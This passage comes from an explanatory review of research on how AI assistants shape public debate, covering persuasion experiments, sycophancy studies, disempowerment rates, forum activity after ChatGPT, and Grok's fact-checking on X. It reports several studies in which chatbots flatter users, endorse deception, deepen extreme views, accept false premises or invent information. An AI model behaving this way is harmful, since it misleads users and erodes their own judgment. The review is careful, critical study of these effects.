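The increase with one assistant is small, perhaps because the assistants gave feedback of no more than fifty words at a time and people did the writing. Heavier use may have larger effects. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people without one. Some of the writers may therefore have disagreed in ways their essays didn't show.

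When writers get access to a model could also matter. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that writers who had a model from the start saw more valid arguments than those who got it late. But when the writers with early access had more time, they added almost no arguments of their own, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had a reasonable list.

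The main evidence that AI can instead broaden people's ideas comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). Participants saw a set of examples and then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Adding AI ideas to the human examples made participants' ideas more varied but not more creative on average. A resident who reads an assistant's suggestions alongside her neighbours' posts might benefit in the same way, but one who stops reading the posts might not, because the AI ideas in the study supplemented human ones.

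The wider literature points mostly towards less variety. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence on language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. In one study it covers, Indian participants who used AI suggestions wrote about topics such as food more like American participants did, with fewer references to local rituals and customs. The review also reports that models tend to give explicit, step-by-step explanations rather than intuitive or associative ones.

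Much of this evidence concerns style or short tasks, and Sourati and colleagues point out that researchers still lack long-term studies of how people think after sustained use. The experiments show that assistants can narrow what a group writes while its members are using them, but not how far a town's arguments have already narrowed, or whether they would become as varied as before if residents stopped using assistants.

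### Would a personal assistant preserve variety?

If one shared assistant makes people sound alike, an assistant that adapts to each person might prevent this. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) works out when it should do so for writing style. In the paper's model, each writer has a fixed preferred style and moves a fraction λ of the way from it towards the assistant's style. With a shared assistant, the difference between any two writers eventually shrinks to 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. If λ is 0.5, half of it remains.

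A personalised assistant learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. If ρ is the share of its new material that comes from its user, the fraction of the difference that remains is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.5, the writers keep 50 percent of their differences when ρ is 0, 67 percent when it is 0.5, and all of them when it is 1. Personalisation therefore preserves variety if the assistant learns from the individual and that person still has a style of their own. An assistant that learns how to write from everyone preserves no more variety than a shared one, even if it remembers each user's name.

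The model describes style and is not meant to cover ideas or reasoning. Personalising arguments looks harder. When Spangher and colleagues told models to write as a union or a company, the share of the models' claims that matched real comments hardly changed. Giving GPT-5 facts from other public comments raised that share from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. The models seemed to need information about what people knew and cared about, which a label such as "union" could not supply.

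The model also explains why writers might choose to sound alike even if they all regret the result. Suppose each writer gives a weight of 3 to fitting in with the common style, 1 to standing out from the others, and 1 to staying true to their own style. Under Thejaswi and colleagues' formulas, each writer then moves two-thirds of the way to the common style, although the group would be better off if everyone moved only halfway. Writers move too far because each ignores how moving toward the common style makes it harder for the others to stand out.

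If nobody values standing out, the convergence the writers choose is also best for the group. But this calculation counts only what writers gain. A planning committee that learns from distinctive letters would also lose something if everyone conformed.

### When fewer arguments are enough

For some questions, variety is a defect. Every resident should get the same closing date for comments, and an assistant that offered a range of views on whether smoking causes cancer would mislead people. Shared conventions can help too. If assistants teach residents which objections the planning rules allow, the residents' letters may become more alike and more effective. But the value of such agreement depends on the evidence behind it.

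Residents may also drop arguments after discussing them, because someone has shown that a traffic figure is out of date or that two proposals are effectively the same. The shorter list is then a result of deliberation. A short list is more worrying if the assistant supplies it before the discussion starts, because residents never consider the arguments it left out.

Kim and colleagues caution that a distinctive argument is not necessarily a good one. One human writer in the cleanliness debate argued that peace comes from accepting life's messiness, an argument that a health department would not need. Models can also supply reasons that people miss. When asked whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on their tables, three of the five models suggested removing them to improve public health, but none of the six human writers made this their main argument.

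In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of four human writers proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowds and pay for overdue maintenance. None of the five AI models made that argument. A park service could reasonably reject higher fees, but it would have to know about the option first.

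## Do people who consult assistants become better informed or easier to sway?

A resident who gets a short list of arguments from an assistant may still learn more about the planning application than she would have alone. She may also adopt the assistant's opinion. Researchers have tested both possibilities in randomised experiments, but most of these follow each person through only one or two conversations.

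### What people learn

The most direct evidence on learning comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election. Among those who used chatbots, 32 percent had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the vote. Metaxa and Engler's figure of 13 percent of eligible voters comes from this survey. But when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9 percent of respondents named chatbots, compared with 54 percent for television, so "about one in ten" is a safer summary than 13 percent.

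The team then ran a trial with 1,147 other people, who rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, then rated the statements again.

Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and chatbots differed from search by 0.02. The plausible range for that difference runs from -0.09 to 0.13, so people could have learned anywhere from roughly a third less to half more from chatbots than from search. The trial rules out chatbots being far worse than search, but it doesn't show that the two are exactly equal. Chatbot users also finished in about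 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two representative American samples. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

Chatbots built for elections may do better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could consult the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and others the usual digital guide. The chatbot group answered in-depth questions better. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports that a similar tool taught people where parties stood without changing what they thought of the parties. So a chatbot can inform people without swaying them, at least when its builders choose the material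 and design it to be balanced.

How much people retain is less clear. Metaxa and Engler cite research suggesting that people may learn more shallowly from a model's summary than from searching the web. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), more than 4,000 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged whether news items were accurate. Some received corrections through a chatbot, while others got links, a fixed explanation or nothing. When they judged items without help a week later, the benefits of talking to the chatbot did not always persist.

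### How good is the information?

The British trial used models from 2024, most of which could not search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. The multiple-choice questions had five options each and came from BBC services in six languages.

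| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Earlier systems had scored 70 to 80 percent on comparable tests. But real users don't supply five possible answers, and when the chatbots had to write their own answers, even the best did 11 to 13 percent worse. BBC articles are also easy to find online, so a question about a small town's council would probably be harder.

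Over 70 percent of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right article, it usually gave the right answer. This matters for the market dispute, where the facts may appear only in a local paper or a scanned planning document.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Hindi speakers got worse service from every company, which weakens the democratic function.

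Models did worst on questions containing a subtle mistake. Their accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. If the stallholder has misheard a rumour and asks why the council has *already* sold the car park, she may get a fluent explanation of a sale that never happened. The trials of learning gave people a topic to research, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people start with a mistaken belief.

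### How far can a chatbot move opinions?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

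The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Giving the model personal information about each user added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect in these experiments, although many people have worried that chatbots will persuade by tailoring their arguments. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, more than telling it to use moral appeals or storytelling. Training mattered too, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI may not have intended this difference, so an ordinary update could change how much an assistant sways its users without anyone deciding that it should.

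The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
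| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A user of the most persuasive version would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. She would also hear about fifteen accurate ones instead of five, so the effect on her knowledge is hard to judge.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that the models' false claims were not what persuaded people. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

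The experiments also don't prove that facts were what persuaded people. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, but that identifying the effect of what was said requires further assumptions, because participants help shape what is said. Someone who asks searching questions will get more facts from a chatbot than someone who types "ok", and may also be easier or harder to persuade.

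Experiments during election campaigns found smaller but substantial effects. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a model supporting a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that talking to a pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of an advert. About a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found lasted more than a month. David Rand, who worked on both this study and Hackenburg's, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

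Other experiments compared chatbots with people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that, among 5,198 participants, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed views on immigration about as much as a video of a human advocate did, both immediately and five weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than human experts, who included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These conversations were typed, which suits a machine that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds, while a canvasser on the doorstep has other advantages.

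*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. This is consistent with the small effect of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but not with the large advantage they found for conversation. Their study had far more participants, so their estimate deserves more weight, although the tasks also differed.

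### Would this happen in ordinary use?

In nearly all these persuasion experiments, the researchers had told the model to persuade. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election studies knew it would try. Most people who bring politics to an assistant want information or practical help instead. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Much of this involved dealing with public institutions.

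Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* reports that 7 percent of respondents to a survey about the 2026 Scottish Parliament election said they had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. Among those aged 16 to 24, the figure was 13 percent. But asking for help deciding is different from sitting through nine minutes of advocacy, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot if they weren't paid to.

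The British voter study gives a better idea of what happens when people do their own research. In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues secretly told GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. This doesn't contradict Hackenburg's findings, because the two studies measured different things. Luettgau tested whether the instructions changed the effect of checking facts with a chatbot, while Hackenburg compared people who heard a case for a political position with people who heard no such case.

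People also have some defences against being swayed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion would help protect the stallholder from a slanted assistant, but it would also make her less likely to accept a correction from an honest one.

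### What agreement does to people

An assistant can affect people's politics by making them surer of what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this through three experiments with 3,285 people, using four models and four political topics, including gun control. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. People also preferred these chatbots to ones that challenged them.

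Luettgau's trial found no increase in extremism when assistants were instructed to be sycophantic, but its measure could easily have missed one because it counted people as changing only if their views crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who went from mildly to furiously opposing the flats would not have counted.

The evidence about mutual respect comes from personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

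Cheng's team found a possible reason in the replies, which were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Replies like these could also damage the ethical function in the market dispute. But findings about quarrels between friends may not apply to planning disputes, because people have more reason to make up with a friend than with a stranger at a public meeting.

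### What 1.5 million conversations show

Experiments can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". By this they mean that someone's beliefs become inaccurate, or their judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. They used Claude models to screen and classify the conversations so that researchers did not have to read users' private messages.

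*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript. The rates below are for severe cases, and the last two come from a summary of the study.

| Type | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
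| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential was more common. It appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 percent of those about software development.

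In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Users can't mark a conversation down for a false belief they haven't noticed, so a developer who relied on ratings would miss this harm or even reward it.

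Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model and found that choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but this part of training still wasn't solving the problem.

The rates are rough. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters over 95 percent of the time, but there are only four levels, so a severe case labeled moderate would still count as close. The study covered one company's users and looked at each conversation separately. Among conversations that users rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect changes in who was using Claude or leaving ratings.

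One of the paper's examples resembles the market dispute. Someone who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment, which then fails to express what they think. This may be one of the more important risks for public debate, since so much political use of assistants involves writing and documents. But the severity scale measures how much of their life a person hands over to an AI, so a single letter that misstates the stallholder's reasons would count as a minor case, even if the council hears nothing else from her.

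### From one user to a town

None of these averages shows what happens to the town's knowledge as a whole. Suppose there are ten important facts about the flats, and each of 100 residents knows four of them, distributed roughly at random. Almost certainly, somebody knows each fact. Now suppose the residents rely only on an assistant, which teaches them all the same six facts. Each resident knows six facts instead of four, but nobody in the town knows the other four. As with the 101 voters, individuals improve while the group loses something.

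A trial that tests everyone on the same statements, as Luettgau's did, can't detect that loss. The loss may be smaller in practice. Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots draw on noticeably different sources for the same news, so residents who use different assistants may learn different things. But this helps little where all the assistants share a weakness, as they did in Hindi.

Persuasion adds up differently. Let *s* be the share of residents who discuss the flats with an assistant, *τ* the number of points by which it moves each of them, and *p* the share of those conversations that push in favour of the flats, with the rest pushing equally hard against. The town's average opinion then moves by

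$$\Delta = s\,\tau\,(2p-1)$$

If 20 percent of residents use assistants and each user moves ten points toward the side their assistant favours, the average across all residents shifts by two points when every assistant favours the flats, by one point when assistants favour them in three-quarters of conversations, and not at all when the conversations split evenly. Hackenburg's models moved people about ten points when used to persuade, so an assistant that merely leaned one way would probably move them less.

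The average shift in opinion can be zero even when opinions change a lot. In a town with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, if assistants agree with their users and move supporters up ten points and opponents down ten, the gap between the two groups grows by 20 points. If assistants argue against their users and move each group ten points the other way, the gap shrinks by 20 points, and the average shift is again zero.

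It matters less whether assistants all lean the same way if the sources people would otherwise use lean that way too. In Luettgau's first trial, people who researched the four topics moved towards progressive views by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. If that held more widely, switching between search and chatbots would hardly change the town's average opinion.

All of this assumes each resident has one conversation, but many will have hundreds. Suppose a conversation moves someone ten points, 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, and they have a similar conversation every month. If the effects simply add up, the total after each conversation approaches about 17 points. If people get bored or start arguing back, it could be much less. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* calls for a six-month experiment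 because nobody has properly tested whether regular use moderates people's views or reflects them back.

Field evidence is only beginning to arrive. According to the registration for a 2026 trial in Benin, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, there is almost no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots. The trial offers university students a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp around the presidential election, offers some of them a fact-checking chatbot as well, and measures their knowledge, attitudes and engagement with the election.

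Researchers know even less about what users tell other people, because the main trials measured only what participants believed. If the stallholder repeats an assistant's figure about rents to twenty customers a day, it reaches people who have never used a chatbot, and some of them will correct her. A study that interviewed only the stallholder would miss how the figure spread and how it was corrected.

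## What happened to online forums and shared knowledge sources after assistants arrived?

Online forums keep a public record of how people argue with one another, so researchers can look for changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers who experiment with social media feeds can randomly choose who gets an altered feed, but ChatGPT became available to most people at once. This makes it hard to work out what would have happened without it, so many studies of forums use a method called difference-in-differences.

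Suppose a council makes parking free in March, and sales at the weekly market rise 10 percent over the next three months. Some of that rise may be due to spring. If sales rose 7 percent at a similar market in the next town, where parking still cost money, the method attributes the other 3 points to free parking. It assumes that the two markets would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so anything unusual at the second market distorts the result. If a flood had cut sales there by 5 percent, free parking would seem to have added 15 points.

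### Did ChatGPT polarise Reddit?

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, applied this method to r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, and compared the six months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. To measure slant, they counted phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" (liberal) and "gas prices" (conservative). Scores were negative for liberal comments and positive for conservative ones. They then labelled each author liberal, neutral or conservative, using the author's average score from June to the start of December 2021.

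Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT increased ideological polarization (the distance between the two sides' positions) but reduced affective polarization (the dislike between them). Compared with the year before, liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 more conservative. The researchers say shifts of this size are enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30 percent of their side.

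In Wang and colleagues' estimates, liberal authors' average score changed by -0.0001 after ChatGPT's release and conservative authors' by -0.0003, so the gap between them hardly changed. Nearly the whole estimated effect comes from the comparison year, 2021, when liberals and conservatives each moved 0.0029 towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence. They treat the 2021 movement as seasonal, which would mean that ChatGPT stopped the two sides from converging as they normally do at that time of year.

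A more likely explanation is regression to the mean. If a teacher picks the ten pupils with the best scores on a test, their average will usually fall on the next one, because some of them were lucky the first time. At least half of the comments on r/politics have a slant of exactly zero, so someone who rarely posts could be labelled liberal for one remark about gun violence in October 2021. That person's later comments will probably score closer to zero, even if their politics stay the same. The labelling period ended almost exactly where Wang and colleagues divided the comparison year into "before" and "after", so the labels were based on all of the "before" comments and almost none of the "after" comments.

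To rule out other explanations, the researchers reran the analysis with false release dates. Moving the date back by a year or by six months gave an apparent effect in the opposite direction, which they took as evidence that Reddit was not already polarising. That is a fair reading, but regression to the mean predicts the same reversal. The change at each date, worked out from their coefficients, makes the pattern clearer:

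| Date | What happened then | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | Nothing relevant to the labels | -0.0003 | -0.0001 |
| 30 May 2021 | Labelling period about to begin | -0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| 30 November 2021 | Labelling period about to end | +0.0029 | -0.0029 |
| 30 May 2022 | Nothing relevant to the labels | +0.0003 | -0.0002 |
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | -0.0001 | -0.0003 |

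Authors moved away from the centre when the labelling period began, moved back when it ended, and barely moved at any other time. If the 2021 movement were seasonal, a similar shift should also appear in late 2020. A third test used the date of the 2022 midterm elections and showed little effect. But the whole comparison period in that test fell inside the labelling period, so regression to the mean would not have produced much of an effect either.

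The estimated effect was about four times larger among people who had posted fewer than about 20 comments during the labelling period. Wang and colleagues think these people were the most likely to use ChatGPT, because their comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the comparison year. In the release year itself, however, their comments stayed about the same length, and AI-detection software rated them as slightly more human than before. Labels based on a few comments are also the least reliable.

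The August 2026 version of the paper keeps the main estimates and does not resolve this problem. ChatGPT may still have polarised the forum, but these figures are poor evidence that it did. The researchers could test their explanation by labelling authors using comments posted before June 2021 and repeating the comparison.

### More civil, but by how much?

The finding on civility is better supported. Hostility scores fell by about 0.004 after the release but hardly changed in the comparison year, and the researchers had not chosen the commenters for being hostile. The drop is small, at less than 4 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much comments usually vary. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which is barely statistically significant by the loosest of the usual standards. According to Wang and colleagues, this would take a typical comment to the 20th percentile, but most comments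 score so close to zero that a tiny change moves them far up or down the ranking.

The end of the midterm campaign could also explain the drop in hostility. Americans voted on 8 November 2022, and a political forum may well calm down after an election. The comparison year had no midterms, so the method can't remove that effect. Comments that the software classed as human-written also became less hostile, which the researchers interpret as a sign that polite AI text had changed the forum's norms. This would be a spillover, an effect on people who did not use the tool. The end of the campaign could have produced the same result.

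Wang and colleagues also found that comments classed as AI-written leaned towards the position of whatever they were replying to, which they attribute to sycophancy. An earlier version of the paper classed a comment as AI-written if its "human" score was below 30 percent. The median score was 16.5 percent, so more than half the comments would count as AI-written, even though nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT existed. The August version describes the cut-off as the lowest 30 percent of scores, which is still a lot of comments to attribute to ChatGPT's first three months.

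Counting phrases also can't distinguish agreement from disagreement. People who attack "voter ID laws" use the same phrase as people who defend them, so a reply that restates a post before disagreeing with it may seem to share the post's politics. The researchers compared their slant scores with seven automatic classifiers of political text, and even the closest match explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether assistants made people on Reddit agree with each other more.

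### Fewer questions asked in public

There is better evidence that people stopped using a public forum when they could ask an assistant instead. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and anyone can read the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to those sites. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages.

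This comparison is more convincing than the Reddit one because it uses several sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, and the fall was largest where ChatGPT was most useful. Programmers in Russia and China could still get access by other routes, so the true effect may be larger. Stack Overflow has since shrunk much further. By the end of 2025, it received a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak in the mid-2010s. But the site was declining before ChatGPT, so assistants can't explain the whole fall.

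Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found fewer visits and questions on Stack Overflow, but no sign of decline in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggest that social ties protected the Reddit groups. If so, a neighbourhood forum where people know each other might decline less than a site people visit only for answers.

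The effects on Wikipedia are less clear. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl found no overall fall in views, visitors, edits or editors across twelve language editions, though page views grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu and colleagues compared articles by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. Among new and popular articles, the more similar ones lost more views and edits than the others, a shift that could easily be hidden in an overall count.

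More recent traffic figures are worse for Wikipedia. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed AI-written answers, including those in search engines, and younger people's preference for social video. These figures only compare two years of Wikipedia traffic, with no similar site to show what would have happened otherwise.

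A fall in contributions doesn't show that quality has fallen. Suppose a forum gets 100 questions a day, 60 of which someone has already answered there. If assistants deal with those 60, the forum loses most of its traffic but hardly any knowledge. On Stack Overflow, however, posts fell by a quarter, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how users rated the remaining ones. If people had stopped asking only the weak questions, the average rating should have risen, so the site seems to have lost many useful posts too.

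Those ratings don't cover the answers people got from assistants instead, which may have been just as good or better. But nobody else can use or correct a private answer. Losing readers doesn't make a Wikipedia article worse, but it could do harm later if fewer people went on to correct mistakes or argue about wording on the public pages where editors settle disputes. Visits to those pages and the number of new editors would be better early warnings than total views.

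### Asking Grok in public

On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can reply to a post by tagging Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and asking whether the post is true. Other people can see the answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted almost 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests between February and September 2025, most of them to Grok and the rest to a rival called Perplexity.

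Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both groups more often asked for checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

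Human fact-checkers often disagree with each other, which limits how closely Grok could be expected to match them. On a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings matched a professional fact-checker's 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64 percent of the time. In later figures from the same research, based on 188 posts, the rates were 57.9 percent for Grok and 59.3 percent for the fact-checkers. By the later figures, Grok agreed with a fact-checker nearly as often as another professional did, although both samples are small. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated a post true and the other rated it false.

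An average can also hide failures that occur when people most need help. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties in June 2025, when X was full of old videos from other wars and AI-generated footage of strikes that never happened.

X also has a slower, human system for checking posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes, and X displays a note once contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. An earlier version of the research by Renault and colleagues found that the bots usually agreed when a note described a post as misleading, but rated 21 to 28 percent of such posts as true.

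Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Only 4.9 percent of the posts people asked about ever received a note. Grok usually answered within three minutes, whereas a note that contributors rated helpful typically arrived 21 hours after the post. But half of Grok's replies got no more than 44 views, so these public answers worked much like private ones.

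Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that Grok partly fills a gap left by Community Notes. X does not display notes that say a post is *not* misleading, so Community Notes can't publicly reassure people who doubt an accurate post. Volunteers had still written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 fact-check requests from January and February 2026 and examined the posts that Grok had called either true or false. Grok judged 51.4 percent of them to be true, so about half the time people were doubting something that was probably accurate.

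The 51.4 percent figure is based on Grok's own judgment. Perplexity's verdicts matched about four in five of Grok's true and false verdicts in a sample that Wack and Warren checked, but the two models may share some errors. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gave people little help in checking the verdict.

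### Are assistants replacing the volunteers?

If people can ask Grok, they may stop contributing to Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, there were fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected. Three months is a short time from which to infer a trend, and participation may have been falling for other reasons. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that people use the bots instead, but don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the decline.

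Bobek and colleagues see the two systems as complementary, because posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive helpful notes. Their finding doesn't contradict Zhou and Hou's. If volunteers stop writing notes because Grok seems to be doing the job, notes become rarer on all kinds of posts, including those nobody asked Grok about, so comparing posts won't reveal the loss.

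Losing a few contributors could matter a great deal. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that about 40,000 people a month were writing notes by late 2024, but that the most prolific 1 percent had written 36 percent of the helpful notes since the start of that year.

AI is also replacing volunteers within Community Notes, which began accepting AI-written notes in September 2025. Indicator reported that their share of helpful notes rose from an average of 11 percent in December to about 18 percent in early January, and later that eight bots were writing half of the notes. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that people clearly value them. The bots may well write good notes, and human contributors still rate them, but Community Notes was useful partly because it gave people a check that didn't depend on a model.

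### Willingness and trust

Assistants may also affect whether people want to take part in public discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or dealing with disruption. The survey described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as the work of an AI and the other three as the work of a human. After each task, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they thought the discussion would be.

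People were less willing to join when an AI did the work, and they expected a worse discussion. These effects were weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to machines, and stronger among those who worried more about AI's risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation that doesn't follow the familiar ones of education and income. If a council announced that an AI would run its public meetings, people who distrust AI might stay away, whatever they think of the flats.

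Respondents reacted to short descriptions, so the survey measured what they thought they would do. Some might change their minds after attending a well-run meeting, and attitudes may have shifted since early 2025. The council could let people choose a human facilitator and then see who turns up, rather than hiding the AI to avoid the penalty.

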